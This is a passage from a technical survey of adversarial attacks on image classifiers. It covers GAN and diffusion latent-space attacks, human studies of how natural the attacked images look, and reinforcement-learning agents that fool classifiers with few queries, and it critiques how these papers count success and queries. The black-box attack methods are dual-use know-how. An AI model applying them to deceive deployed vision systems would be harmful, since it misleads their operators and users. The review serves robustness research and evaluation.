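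Flatness alone is not sufficient, since Niu and colleagues found that an earlier attack, PGN, reached flat regions with lower loss and transferred less well. A generator might also favour flat maxima, because its output for one image has to remain effective after small weight changes that suit other images. Niu and colleagues measured flatness only for gradient attacks, so measuring it for LTP's perturbations would test this idea directly.

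## Searching the latent space of GANs and diffusion models

An attacker can take a generative model trained only to produce ordinary images and search its possible outputs for ones the classifier gets wrong. The model $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the set of all such lists is its latent space. Nearby points usually give similar images, so a small step in latent space might thicken a pen stroke or sharpen a roof, while a small step in pixel space usually adds something like noise. The attacker hopes that every image along the way looks natural, even if many pixels change a lot.

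### Two GAN searches and the true label

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on MNIST digits with a 64-dimensional latent space, plus an inverter $I$ that estimates the latent vector of a given image. Their attack looks for the closest latent vector whose image changes the prediction:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that } f(G(z)) \ne f(x)$$

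The search needs no gradient, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests. In each round, it samples 5,000 latent vectors near $I(x)$ and submits their images to the classifier. It then widens the range by 0.01 and repeats until an image changes the prediction. Against LeNet, a small convolutional network, the successful vectors were 1.61 from $I(x)$ on average. Reaching that distance would take about 160 rounds and 800,000 queries per image. A coarse-to-fine version is about four times faster but still needs far too many queries for most online services.

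A changed prediction is an error only if the true class has stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues assume that small latent steps preserve the class, and acknowledge that larger ones can change it. When they attacked a classifier that distinguished churches from towers, some changes sharpened a roof, but others turned a tree into a tower, which may make "tower" the right answer. In a pilot study on 20 digits, people judged that 71% of the images made against LeNet looked handwritten, but the researchers did not ask them which digit they saw.

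Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, built the human label into the definition. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image to which the classifier gives a different label than people do. It needs no original image and no limit on pixel changes. Their GAN takes a class as well as a latent vector, and the search for an image of class $s$ that the classifier labels $t$ minimises

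$$L = -\log f(t \mid G(z,s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) - \lambda_2 \log c(s \mid G(z,s))$$

The term in $f$ rewards fooling the target classifier. The sum keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, because otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same image. $\epsilon$ limits the latent change, not the pixel change. The term in $c$ keeps the image recognisable as class $s$, where $c$ is a classifier trained alongside the GAN.

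Five paid workers then labelled each image, or answered that it showed no valid class, and the majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, these votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time. Song and colleagues tested two certified defences, which are classifiers with a mathematically proven limit on how often small perturbations can succeed. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the limits were 35.0% and 5.8%. The GAN attack succeeded against the same two defences 86.6% and 88.8% of the time.

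These results do not contradict the proofs, which don't cover newly generated images. The percentages also measure different things. Every image shown to the workers had already fooled the classifier, so the success rate is the share of those images that the workers judged to have kept the intended label. For the digit 1, only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images passed this check.

Song and colleagues' images also transferred poorly. An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 92.7% of those that had fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network and passed the human check.

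### From GANs to diffusion models

Later attacks mostly replace the GAN with a diffusion model. Training adds random noise to images in small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, does this on a compressed version of the image. Its encoder turns the 196,608 values of a 256-pixel colour image into 4,096 numbers, and its decoder turns them back into pixels.

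To alter an existing image, an attacker usually runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards to find a noisy latent that reproduces the image. The attacker then changes this latent and denoises it. Beerens and Higham (2025) describe several attacks of this kind in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*.

DiffAttack, TRAIL and Latent Transfer Attack all still need a surrogate classifier's gradient. If $x' = G(z)$ is the generated image, the chain rule gives

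$$\nabla_z L = J_G(z)^\top\, \nabla_{x'} L$$

The surrogate supplies $\nabla_{x'} L$, the same gradient that PGD uses. The matrix $J_G$, the derivatives of the image with respect to the latent, converts this gradient into a direction in latent space. These are therefore gradient attacks that pass through a generative model. The attack by Song and colleagues works the same way but uses the target's own gradient, and only the search by Zhao and colleagues uses no gradient.

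**DiffAttack** changes the latent to minimise a loss with three parts:

$$L = -a\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + b\, \mathrm{Var}(C) + c\, \|S' - S\|^2$$

The cross-entropy term makes the surrogate misclassify the image. The diffusion model's cross-attention map, $C$, records how strongly each part of the image responds to the image's text description. Lowering its variance spreads the response evenly, so the object no longer stands out to the diffusion model either. The self-attention maps before and after the change, $S$ and $S'$, record how parts of the image relate to one another. Keeping them similar preserves the layout.

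In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DiffAttack fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 92.3% of images but averaged only 48.2% over all thirteen classifiers and defences. On the three unseen convolutional networks it averaged 49.9%, about the same as MI-FGSM's 49.6%. On the four transformers it reached 41.7%, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM, so the diffusion model seems to help attacks transfer across architectures. LTP, the best of the trained generators, scored far higher on both groups.

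**TRAIL** changes the diffusion model itself. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, update the weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network 100 times for each image. In each round they add a little noise to the image's latent (8 steps out of 80), denoise it with the current weights, and adjust the weights to lower

$$L = -\alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \frac{\beta}{N} \|x - x'\|$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. To save memory, the gradient passes through only one denoising prediction, made from a randomly chosen step. After these updates, the adapted model produces the final image, with the loss gradient also steering each denoising step. Anyone implementing the method should note that the printed formula for the cross-entropy term lacks the minus sign described in the text. Without it, the updates would make the surrogate more accurate.

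TRAIL is a per-input attack because it trains its network afresh for each image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 75.1% on seven unseen classifiers, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack. Both figures probably include some errors the attacks didn't cause, since the same classifiers got an average of 10.4% of the clean images wrong. With the transformer Swin-B as the surrogate, TRAIL beat the next-best attack by only half a percentage point. Xue and colleagues compare TRAIL only with other unrestricted attacks, so their results don't show whether it beats a good attack with a fixed perturbation budget.

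**Latent Transfer Attack** (LTA) skips the denoising process. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, and change the encoded image directly to minimise

$$L(z) = -\mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f(t(x')),\, y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|x|} \sum_i \max\left(|x'_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\, 0\right)$$

Here $t$ is a random resizing and cropping, $|x|$ is the number of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is 16/255 and $\lambda$ is 10. The attack takes 150 steps per image and averages the loss over four random transformations at each step, which makes 600 passes through the surrogate. Every ten steps it also blurs the latent change slightly. The blur makes the images look better but, with everything else the same, lowers the average success rate from 98.2% to 89.9%.

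With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 88.7% on eight unseen classifiers, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best pixel-based attack tested. Most of LTA's advantage was on transformers. On ViT, it succeeded on 71.3% of images and BFA on 49.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes rather than fine texture, and they found that LTA's perturbations are indeed concentrated at low spatial frequencies.

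The results for TRAIL and LTA cannot be combined into one ranking because the success rate of their shared baseline, DiffAttack, differed between tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled MobileNet-v2 on 77.0% of images in the tests by Xue and colleagues, but on only 51.5% in those by Shaar and colleagues and 51.3% in the benchmark.

### How natural the images look

Shaar and colleagues showed eight people 50 images from each of four attacks, along with 50 clean ones, and asked whether each image was original or modified. The table shows their answers, the attacks' average success on the eight unseen classifiers, and the time per image. GI-FGSM and P2FA are pixel-based attacks.

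| Attack | Success on unseen classifiers | Judged original | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 46.2% | 19.2% | 0.5 s |
| P2FA | 81.3% | 11.5% | 22.7 s |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 57.0% | 68.4 s |
| LTA | 88.7% | 19.0% | 38.1 s |

DiffAttack's images look much more natural than GI-FGSM's at about the same success rate, but making 1,000 of them takes 19 hours instead of nine minutes. LTA's images look no more natural than GI-FGSM's, so searching a latent space does not guarantee a natural result.

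Even DiffAttack's changes are noticeable. People judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, but only 57.0% of DiffAttack's. An invisible attack would match the clean images, so the right baseline is 91.5%, not the 50% expected from guessing.

A much larger study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion. In it, 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). DiffAttack's images averaged −1.39, while the real images shown with them averaged 1.00. An attack passed if a statistical test showed that the gap was no more than 0.2. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen when a study has too few participants. DiffAttack and all five other unrestricted attacks failed. However, the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which Fazlija and colleagues suggest may force attacks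 to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would.

Automatic measures of image quality are a poor substitute for human judges. The recolouring attack NCF scored best of the six attacks on Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, but people gave its images the lowest ratings. Even TOPIQ, the measure that best matched human ratings, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual images.

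### Comparing these attacks with fixed-budget attacks

An attack that can change pixels freely has more images to choose from than one limited to 16/255, so a higher success rate does not show that its search is better. LTA, for example, has a nominal budget of 16/255 but enforces it only through a penalty. If every pixel value exceeds the limit by four brightness levels, the penalty is about 0.16. Cutting the true class's probability from 10% to 5% lowers the loss by 0.69, so exceeding the limit can easily reduce the total loss.

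The reported image quality shows that some of LTA's images exceeded the budget. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for smaller changes. Changing every value in an image by exactly 16/255 gives a PSNR of 24.05 decibels, so any image within the budget must have a PSNR of at least that. LTA's images averaged 22.26 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With VGG-16, LTA's success on unseen classifiers rose to about 98%, but PSNR fell to 18.75, equivalent to a typical change of about 29 brightness levels. The pixel-based attacks stayed between 24.9 and 27.8. Changing LTA's nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected its success rate, further evidence that the penalty has little effect. Some of LTA's lead may therefore come from making larger changes.

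A fair comparison should measure the specific claim being tested. If a defence claims robustness within a pixel budget, only images inside that budget count against it. A tester can clip the finished images to the budget and resubmit them.

To test whether a classifier agrees with people on realistic images, every attack should start from the same correctly classified images, use the same surrogate and face the same targets. An attempt should count as a success only if the classifier errs and most people still give the original label. If a search fools the classifier on 70% of images and 87% of those keep their label, the success rate is 61%. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Shaar and colleagues report such a check. Asking people whether an image looks modified is no substitute, because an obviously altered image of a dog can still show a dog, and a natural-looking one can show a different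 animal.

Comparisons of these attacks also have to consider success rate and visibility together. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, AdvPP produced the most convincing images but fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of attempts, while NCF succeeded on 92.2%. Running each attack at several strengths would show how often it succeeds at different levels of visibility.

Song and colleagues made one such comparison, against one of the certified defences. They raised PGD's budget to 0.31, where it succeeded on 86.0% of images, close to their own attack's 86.6%. They then showed people pairs of one attacked and one real image. People identified the attacked image 92.9% of the time for PGD and 76.8% for the GAN, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence for the GAN than their results on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where their attack succeeded 85.2% of the time and PGD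 10.4%. They warn that those two figures are not directly comparable because PGD had a small budget there.

As with JPEG compression, a tester should also measure how many errors classifiers make when images pass through the generative model without an attack. When Shaar and colleagues only encoded and decoded their images, the classifiers misclassified 10.2% of them on average. Some of those errors would have occurred on the original images anyway, and testing the originals as well would show how many the model causes.

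## Training a reinforcement-learning agent that carries experience from image to image

Square Attack needs only the target's scores, but it discards what its queries revealed about the classifier when it moves to the next image. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from the same scores and keep what it learns in its policy's weights. As with a generator, training on many images should reduce the work each new attack takes, though the agent, unlike a generator, still queries the target at every step.

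### The attack as a series of decisions

In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) train such an agent on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state consists of the current image, its true label and the target's scores. In each action, the agent picks five of the image's values and changes each by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then submits the changed image to the target and keeps the change only if it helps.

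There are two versions of the agent. The Max Loss agent has a fixed $L_2$ budget, and its reward is the fall in the logarithm of the true class's probability $p$:

$$r_t = \ln p_t - \ln p_{t+1}$$

The Min Norm agent has no fixed budget. Its reward includes a charge for any increase in the perturbation's length $d$:

$$r_t = \ln p_t - \ln p_{t+1} - c\,(d_{t+1} - d_t)$$

Suppose the target gives a clean image's true class a probability of 0.80, and the agent changes five values by +0.05, −0.05, +0.03, −0.02 and +0.04. If the probability drops to 0.72, the Max Loss reward is ln 0.80 − ln 0.72 = 0.105. The perturbation now has an L2 norm of 0.089, so with $c = 0.01$ the Min Norm reward is 0.105 − 0.01 × 0.089 = 0.104. Both agents keep the change. If the next action raises the probability to 0.74, the Max Loss agent undoes that action, having used a query without making progress.

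The distortion penalty is under 1% of the reward in this example, so it only weakly restrains the Min Norm agent. The paper describes $c$ in one place as the weight on lowering confidence and in another as the weight on distortion. The second reading, used here, fits the experiments, where a larger $c$ reduces both distortion and success.

Successive rewards add up to the total fall in log-probability, so halving the probability gives the Max Loss agent a total reward of 0.69 however many steps it takes. But the discount is 0.99, so a reward after 300 steps counts for only 5% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore favours attacks that make progress early.

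Domico and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent first runs its current policy for a batch of steps. A second network, the value network, predicts the return from each state, and the advantage $A$ of an action is how much better it turned out than that prediction. PPO then adjusts the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\eta,\, 1+\eta)\, A\big)\right]$$

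where $\rho$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The clip range $\eta$ starts at 0.1, so making a good action more than 10% likelier brings no further gain in that update. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. The range shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training.

The policy's weights carry over from one image to the next, whereas RIBA, the method of Krone and colleagues, starts afresh on each image.

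### How much the agent learns

Domico and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 policy updates, with three random seeds, against the classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Averaged over the two data sets, the Max Loss agent's success rate rose during training by 13.2% on VGG-16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on ViT. By the end of training, it needed up to 11.3% fewer queries per successful attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9% fewer on SVHN. The Min Norm agent improved less. Its success rate rose by between 5.1% and 9.7%, and it needed fewer queries only on VGG-16, where the number fell by 6.6%.

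If the success figures are percentage points, as in the paper's comparisons with other attacks, the Max Loss agent fooled VGG-16 on about 48% of images before training and about 62% afterwards. An untrained policy proposes more or less random changes, so most of the agent's success comes from trying such changes and keeping those that help, a form of random search that Square Attack also uses. Training increases the success rate by improving the proposed changes.

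The budget supports this reading. An action that changes five untouched values by 0.05 each has a length of 0.112, and seven such actions on different values nearly use up the Max Loss budget of 0.3. Yet successful attacks took an average of 250 to 350 queries. Many of those queries must have gone to changes that failed, that were much smaller than allowed, or that revised values the agent had already altered.

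What the agent learns carries over to new images. In all six combinations of classifier and data set, the Max Loss agent's success rate on images outside its training set was within four percentage points of its rate on the training images, and it was sometimes higher.

### Comparison with Square Attack on new images

The most quoted result is that the agent achieves "17% more attack success with 31% fewer queries" than the best competing attack. It comes from a single case, the Min Norm agent against VGG-16 on SVHN. The full comparison with Square Attack on unseen images looks less one-sided. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success:

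| Data set and target | Square Attack | Max Loss agent | Min Norm agent | Min Norm agent's mean $L_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 53%, 335 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61%, 350 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 31%, 344 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 48%, 263 | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 48%, 273 | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
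| SVHN, ViT | 29%, 262 | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

Square Attack and the Max Loss agent both averaged a distortion of 0.30. In the headline case, the Min Norm agent's perturbations were 40% larger, at 0.42, and larger perturbations make any of these attacks more likely to succeed. The Min Norm agent has a higher success rate than Square Attack in three cases, but it uses more distortion in all three. Testing whether it searches better would require giving Square Attack a budget of 0.42 or counting only the agent's perturbations within 0.30.

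At equal distortion, the Max Loss agent has a higher success rate than Square Attack in four of the six cases, and its average is 48% compared with 45%. Against VGG-16 on SVHN it still leads by 12 points, but it uses only 7% fewer queries instead of 31% fewer. Against ViT on SVHN it leads by three points but uses 31% more queries. The agent therefore seems to be slightly better than Square Attack overall and clearly better on one classifier.

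The Min Norm agent's query counts are low partly because they are averaged over successes only. Against ViT on CIFAR-10, it averaged 148 queries per success to Square Attack's 344, but it succeeded on barely half as many images, probably the easy ones. The success rates also include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. This affects all the attacks alike, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the differences between them.

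Domico and colleagues' agent also beat two other attacks, Bandits and HopSkipJumpAttack, by wider margins. Its advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack is expected, because the agent receives every score from the target while HopSkipJumpAttack uses only the label.

In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, both agents ran through 5,000 consecutive attacks on CIFAR-10. Their average success rate rose from 65.6% in the first 100 attacks to 82.2% in the last 100, while Square Attack averaged 69.1% throughout. However, their median query count still averaged 831 at the end, compared with 784 for Square Attack. The Max Loss agent also had a budget of 0.5, while Square Attack had at most 0.45, and the Min Norm agent had no fixed budget.

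### When the training queries pay for themselves

These averages exclude the queries the agent made during training. Each training step submits one image to the target, so the number of training queries is the number of updates multiplied by the steps per update. The November 2025 revision gives 1,200 updates but not the number of steps. If we assume 2,048 steps per update, training took about 2.5 million queries.

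The agent's largest saving at equal distortion is against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where it needs 259 queries per success and Square Attack needs 350. By the break-even rule from the section on fair tests, a saving of 91 queries per image repays 2.5 million after about 27,000 images. CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000. The other cases take longer:

| Data set and target | Queries saved per success | Break-even |
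|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91 | 27,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 20 | 123,000 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 18 | 137,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 12 | 205,000 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | −22 | Never |
| SVHN, ViT | −82 | Never |

The assumed number of steps may well be too low. The March version lists 4,096 steps and 32 parallel copies of the environment. If the copies share the 4,096 steps, the best case rises to 54,000 images. If each copy runs 4,096 steps, training takes 157 million queries and the best case rises to 1.7 million images.

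The table excludes queries used in failed attacks. If every failure against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 queries, the agent would average 526 queries per image and Square Attack 603. The saving would be 78 queries per image and the break-even point about 32,000 images. A higher query limit favours the agent where it fails less often than Square Attack.

Training episodes are real attacks, and many of them succeed. For an attacker who wanted to perturb the training images anyway, the only extra queries are those beyond what Square Attack would have used on them, so the agent's later savings offset its training sooner. This fits the attacker Domico and colleagues have in mind, who targets the same classifier for a long time. A tester with a fixed set of images and a limited number of queries is better off with Square Attack.

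### Earlier agents and what they choose

Earlier designs gave the agent different decisions to make. *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks* (Kulkarni, 2018) had it pick one small block of pixels at a time. *AutoAttacker* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2019) had it output a change for every pixel at once. *Policy-Driven Attack* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used it to choose a search direction when the target returns only labels. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLAB, whose agent decides how many patches of an image to distort and how many to restore.

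| Design | Target's output | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning on pixels | Scores | One block to change | +10 for success, −1 for failure, −0.1 for each change before that |
| AutoAttacker | Scores | A change to every pixel | The target class's score and its lead, plus a bonus for small changes |
| Policy-Driven Attack | Label | A search direction | 0, 1 or 2, depending on how far it cuts the distortion |
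| RLAB | Scores | Numbers of patches to distort and restore | Shift in the class probabilities per unit of distortion |
| Adversarial Agents | Scores | Five values and their changes | Fall in log-probability, with or without a charge for distortion |

**Deep Q-learning on pixels** is the simplest of these. Kulkarni divides an MNIST digit into 196 blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and each action adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to one block. The agent may make 15 changes per image. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and training moves each estimate towards

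$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent mostly takes random actions at first and later picks the block with the highest estimate. With the discount of 0.9, changing the label on the third attempt is worth 7.9, on the fifteenth it is worth 1.5, and failing altogether is worth −1. A successful agent thus has a strong reason to be quick, but the reward does not tell it whether an individual change helped, as the reward in *Adversarial Agents* does.

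After training on 5,000 MNIST test images, the agent changed the labels of 52.9% of another 5,000 with $\lambda = 0.5$, while choosing blocks at random changed 0.6%. On CIFAR-10, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the rates were 43.9% and 10.9%. The agent had evidently learned something general about where the classifiers were weak. To turn a 1 into a 7, for example, it altered only blocks to the left of the stroke. However, random choice is a weak baseline because it keeps even the changes that hurt the attack. A random search that discarded them would have been a harder test.

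Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed AutoAttacker to use what it learned from querying the classifier on one image when attacking the next. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which an actor network outputs an action and a critic network estimates its return. The actor's output had 784 values, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit. They note that standard control problems for such algorithms rarely require more than 20 values.

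AutoAttacker's results, reported as preliminary, were weak. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 6% of images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 44% with up to 0.4. GenAttack, an evolutionary search, had reached 100% at 0.3, although it needed 996 queries on average. AutoAttacker's untargeted attacks succeeded on 73.4% of images at 0.4.

Some of the targeted successes may have come from the exploration noise rather than the learned policy. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues added noise to each action to encourage exploration, and for targeted attacks this noise pointed from the original image towards a real image of the target class. Running the attack with the noise alone would have shown how much the policy contributed.

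Training also went wrong in two ways. If the noise was too uniform, the critic was trained only on similar actions and provided no useful gradient to the actor, which kept producing similar actions. In other runs, the critic's estimates grew uncontrollably when a high discount factor was combined with a reward term that depends on the action's size. That term is a constant divided by the size, so it grows without limit as the action shrinks, and an agent can get a large reward by taking actions close to zero. Subtracting a penalty for distortion, as the Min Norm agent does, avoids this.

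### Policy-Driven Attack: learning from labels alone

When the target returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave the label the same, so the attacker learns little from them. Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Queries are informative at the boundary between two classes, where a small step can change the label. HopSkipJumpAttack finds this boundary by binary search, samples nearby points to estimate the gradient there, takes a step and repeats.

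Policy-Driven Attack replaces the gradient estimate with a direction from the policy. The state consists of the current image on the boundary, the original label and the wrong label. The policy outputs a mean direction $\mu$, and the attack samples 25 directions around it. Measuring exactly how much each direction reduces the distortion would take many queries, so Yan and colleagues do this only for $\mu$ and grade the sampled directions against the result.

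Suppose the current image is 4.0 from the original, and following $\mu$ would bring it to 3.6, an improvement of 0.4. For each sampled direction, the attacker takes a short step and then moves towards the original until the distance is 4.0. If the target now gives the correct label, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the attacker moves the image closer by a quarter of the improvement, to 3.9, and queries the target again. The reward is 2 if the image is still misclassified and 1 if it isn't. Each direction takes at most two queries. The REINFORCE algorithm then shifts the policy towards the sampled directions with the highest rewards.

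The policy network contains a classifier $h$ of its own. For an original label $y$ and a wrong label $y'$, its output is

$$g(x, y, y') = \nabla_x h(x)_{y'} - \nabla_x h(x)_y + b$$

where $b$ is a learned offset. This is the direction in which $h$ moves fastest from the right label towards the wrong one. The policy is therefore a surrogate classifier in all but name, and reinforcement learning keeps correcting it with the target's answers during the attack. In the terms Amos uses, the method is semi-amortized, since it combines a learned starting point with further search on each input.

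Yan and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the directions found by a simpler attack on 5,000 images. The table shows the average $L_2$ distortion after a given number of queries per image, for untargeted attacks on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Lower is better. The last two columns show policies that had their initial training on a different classifier:

| Queries per image | HopSkipJumpAttack | Policy trained on the target | Policy trained on Wide ResNet | Policy trained on a robust ResNet-50 |
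|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.64 | 2.72 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 1.52 | 0.55 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 25,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

With 100 queries, the policy trained on the target produces only a seventh of HopSkipJumpAttack's distortion. By 5,000 queries the two are nearly equal, so the policy greatly reduces distortion early in the attack but hardly changes the final result. On ImageNet, its distortion at 100 queries is about a third of HopSkipJumpAttack's (12.0 versus 36.6), and the advantage disappears by 10,000 queries. Yan and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack with a setting that worked better than its default, which makes the comparison more credible.

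The early lead depends on the initial training. On MNIST, a policy with a randomly initialized classifier inside it did worse than HopSkipJumpAttack at 100 queries, with a distortion of 9.05 compared with 7.27. Initial training on 50 images cut the distortion to 3.03, and training on 5,000 cut it to 2.20, so a small number of images provides most of the benefit.

Yan and colleagues leave the queries for this initial training out of their comparison, reasoning that an attacker with many images can spread those queries over all of them. They sampled 500 directions in each round, and each direction takes at least one query, so a single round on each of 5,000 images takes at least 2.5 million queries. With 50 images, a round takes at least 25,000.

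Training on a local classifier uses no queries to the target, but the policy then performs less well on the target, as the last two columns of the table show. The policy trained on a robust (adversarially trained) ResNet-50 still clearly beats HopSkipJumpAttack at 100 and 500 queries, while the one trained on Wide ResNet beats it only at 100. Domico and colleagues suggest a similar approach, fine-tuning their own agent for new targets, but have not tested it. Running a locally trained policy and then HopSkipJumpAttack looks sensible for a tester who has few queries and sees only labels.

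### RLAB and the queries it leaves out

RLAB divides an image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. At each step, it measures how much the true class's probability would change if it added a little Gaussian noise to each patch or removed noise from it, and ranks the patches in one list for adding and another for removing. The agent takes these rankings, the class probabilities and the last four distortion values as input, then chooses how many patches to distort from the top of the first list and how many to restore from the top of the second, always distorting more than it restores. Restoring patches lets the agent undo early choices that later turn out to be poor. Once the target classifier misclassifies the image, a final clean-up removes any noise that the misclassification does not depend on.

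The reward is the shift in the class probabilities divided by the change in distortion. A step that shifts them by 0.06 and adds 0.02 of distortion earns 3, while one that shifts them by 0.08 and adds 0.04 earns 2. This favours steps that shift the probabilities a lot for little added distortion. But the ratio becomes unstable when restoring patches removes almost as much distortion as the step adds elsewhere, because the divisor is then close to zero.

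Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB fooled ResNet-50 on every ImageNet test image with an average of 169 queries, compared with 401 for Square Attack. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 60. These counts cannot include the queries that measure the patches. Testing each 2-by-2-pixel patch of a 224-by-224 image separately takes 12,544 queries, 74 times the reported average for the whole attack. A CIFAR-10 image takes 256, more than four times the reported average.

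A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025), describes the measurement as a one-shot operation that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. Processing the altered images in parallel saves time, but the target still has to classify every image, and an online service would count or charge for each one. Adding noise to all the patches at once would take only one query but would not show which patches mattered.

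The reported query figures probably count the agent's steps. One illustration in the 2025 paper shows an attack that took 176 steps, close to the reported average of 178 queries for ResNet-50. The count also barely depends on the number of patches. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, an image has just 49 patches, but the reported average falls only to 114. If the 169 queries in the 2023 paper are steps, and each step measures every patch once, an average attack takes about 2.1 million queries. The claim that RLAB is more efficient than Square Attack would then not hold for a target that limits queries.

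The rankings may also account for much of the benefit that the papers credit to reinforcement learning, since the agent chooses only how many patches to take from lists already sorted from most to least sensitive. Running the attack with a fixed number of patches would show how much the learned choice adds.

The 2025 platform is more useful to someone who owns the classifier and can query it freely. The tester can replace Gaussian noise with another kind of distortion, or let the agent choose among several, to see how little of each causes an error. On ResNet-50, the average $L_2$ distortion was 2.48 for noise, 3.93 for changes in brightness, 5.33 for blur and 13.58 for dead pixels. These figures give a rough idea of which everyday faults the classifier tolerates. They are upper limits on the smallest harmful distortion, because another search might find a smaller one. An owner who has the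 weights can use gradients to look for it.

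## Using reinforcement learning to search for a single image's perturbation

The agents in the previous section may need to attack tens of thousands of images before the queries they save make up for those used in training. Other attacks use reinforcement learning only as an optimiser and train a new policy for each image, so they have no upfront training queries to make up for. The alternatives to these attacks are other per-input attacks, such as Square Attack and older methods that estimate the classifier's gradient from its scores.

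### The policy gradient and natural evolution strategies

Suppose a policy draws a perturbation $\delta$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. An episode has one step, in which the attacker submits the perturbed image and receives a reward $R(\delta)$. Training moves $\mu$ to raise the expected reward, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\mu \mathbb{E}[R(\delta)] = \int R(\delta)\, \nabla_\mu p_\mu(\delta)\, d\delta = \int R(\delta)\, p_\mu(\delta)\, \nabla_\mu \log p_\mu(\delta)\, d\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\delta)\, \frac{\delta - \mu}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

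The second step holds because the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The third uses the Gaussian density, whose logarithm is $-\|\delta - \mu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The attacker can estimate the result by averaging over a few samples, without any gradient from the classifier.

This is the REINFORCE policy gradient for a one-step episode. It is also the natural evolution strategies (NES) estimator from black-box optimisation, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used to attack image classifiers in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*. They write each sample as $\mu + \sigma u$, with $u$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and average $R \cdot u / \sigma$. The two formulas are identical because $(\delta - \mu)/\sigma^2$ equals $u/\sigma$.

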